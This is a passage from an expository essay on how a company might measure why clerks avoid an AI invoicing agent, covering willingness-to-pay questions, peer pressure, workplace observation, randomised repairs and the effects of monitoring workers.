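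Even if Ruth answers honestly, the price she names depends on what she believes about the agent. If she wrongly thinks it saves her an hour a day, she will ask too much to give it up. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) found that people would pay the most per month for agentic AI that supported their work, a median of $8.99, but that people who trusted AI more were also more likely to be willing to pay anything at all.

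Pressure from colleagues distorts the price in another way. Bursztyn and colleagues, whose TikTok users wanted payment to leave alone but would have paid for everyone to leave, distinguish two measures:

payment to quit alone = value of having it while others have it − value of lacking it while others have it

benefit from its existence = value of having it while others have it − value of nobody having it

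Suppose that having the agent is worth $10 a week to Ruth when her colleagues also have it, being the only one without it is worth −$20, and nobody having it is worth $25. She would need to be paid $30 a week to give it up alone, but she would be $15 a week better off if the whole department lost it. A company that asked only how much she would need to give it up alone would conclude that she values the agent highly.

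People can be willing to pay more for an AI tool when others use it. Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025), in *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, asked parents what they would pay for a premium AI subscription for their teenager's education. The amount rose by more than 60 percent as the share of other teenagers using AI went from 20 to 80 percent. Telling parents about a possible risk to quantitative skills hardly changed what they would pay, but 57 percent of those told would prefer that no students used AI, compared with 44 percent of those not told. Follow-up experiments suggested that parents weren't simply treating other families' use as a sign of quality. The effect could be much smaller among clerks, who compete less directly than teenagers do.

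The people who agree to take part may also be unrepresentative. Only 57 percent of those who began Bursztyn and colleagues' TikTok survey, and 46 percent of those who began the Instagram one, chose to join the part about deactivating their accounts. At work, the clerks who depend most on the agent might be the most likely to decline, as some developers did when METR asked them to work without AI.

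### Watching the work and repairing the fault

None of these tests would reveal that Graham copies invoices into a chatbot on his phone unless he mentioned it. Somebody has to watch the work, as observers did in the Dutch hospitals, and that can be slow. Data collection for *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode-assisted medication administration in hospitals* ran from 2014 to 2016.

An observer can see that Graham uses a chatbot but may have to ask him why, which is one reason the earlier barcode study combined observation with interviews. Disguising the purpose of the observation, as the Dutch observers did, makes informed consent harder to obtain. An employer that watched its own staff this way could lose their trust, so it would be better to use an outside researcher who reports only group results.

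Once the company has a plausible explanation, it can repair the suspected fault and see whether avoidance falls. Ideally, it would tell all the clerks that the agent had been updated, but give the freight repair to a random half and a minor unrelated change to the rest. The announcement alone might bring people back, and this design separates its effect from the repair's. If avoidance falls only for freight, and only among clerks who got the repair, the freight fault was very probably one reason they avoided the agent.

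There is partial evidence that such a test can work. Dietvorst and colleagues changed one feature, whether people could adjust an imperfect algorithm's forecasts, and found that people chose to use the algorithm more when they could. A failed repair is harder to interpret because the engineers may have fixed the wrong thing, as may have happened at the chemical company Markus studied.

The workers' situation also determines whether a repair noticeably reduces avoidance. Suppose the company repairs the agent so that 100 of the 300 bad fits become good ones, and workers notice the change. At the rates in the earlier example, avoidance would fall by 40 tasks under free choice, by 20 when workers fear losing their jobs, and by only 2 under the mandate. A manager who tested the repair under the mandate would probably conclude that it had failed.

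### Which test to use for which question

This is a reason to test first whether workers choose freely. The best test is to ease the target, because that shows what people stop doing when they have less reason to comply. If there is no formal target, the two payment questions can show whether colleagues are pressuring workers instead.

Testing whether workers can tell when an agent helps them requires a measure that doesn't depend on their opinion. To measure speed, the company could randomise access to the agent by task and compare the results with the workers' estimates, as METR did. Pay can also affect the results. Becker and colleagues paid developers by the hour because bonuses for completed tasks might have led them to split up their work or lower their standards. Blind review is better for measuring correctness, since it can show whether Ines is right about freight and wrong about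 tax codes.

To find out whether workers avoid the agent because of the agent itself or because of the job, the company should first observe which clerks are using another tool. It should then repair the fault that workers complain about. If they still avoid the agent on the repaired tasks, and a blind review shows that it now does them well, the complaint probably wasn't the main reason they avoided it. The company could then change something about the job, such as who signs for the postings, without changing the agent.

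### How testing changes behaviour

Most of these tests involve watching workers more closely, which can change what they do. In *When an AI Judges Your Work* (2026), participants wrote captions for 20 images and could earn a bonus for each one that ranked in the top 30 percent. Those who learned that an AI would judge their captions wrote more, but their work was of lower quality and they used outside tools more often. A clerk who knows software is scoring her overrides might similarly process more invoices with less care, and do some of the work where the software doesn't record it.

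Workers may also dislike monitoring enough to avoid an agent for that reason alone. *The Value, Benefits, and Concerns of Generative AI-Powered Assistance in Writing* (2024) describes earlier research that measured this dislike in money by offering gig workers a choice between a job with monitoring and one without. A company could similarly offer some clerks a version of its agent that keeps no record of individual use. If Tomasz returns to the agent when offered that version, he had been avoiding it because of the record.

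That comparison would need a measure other than the individual log, such as a department total. For the other tests, the finance director could promise that nobody will use the results in performance reviews and have someone outside the department hold the data. Recording a few weeks of overrides from the existing log before announcing anything would also help. If overrides fall in the week of the announcement, while the agent is unchanged and the invoices are much the same, the clerks are probably reacting to being watched.
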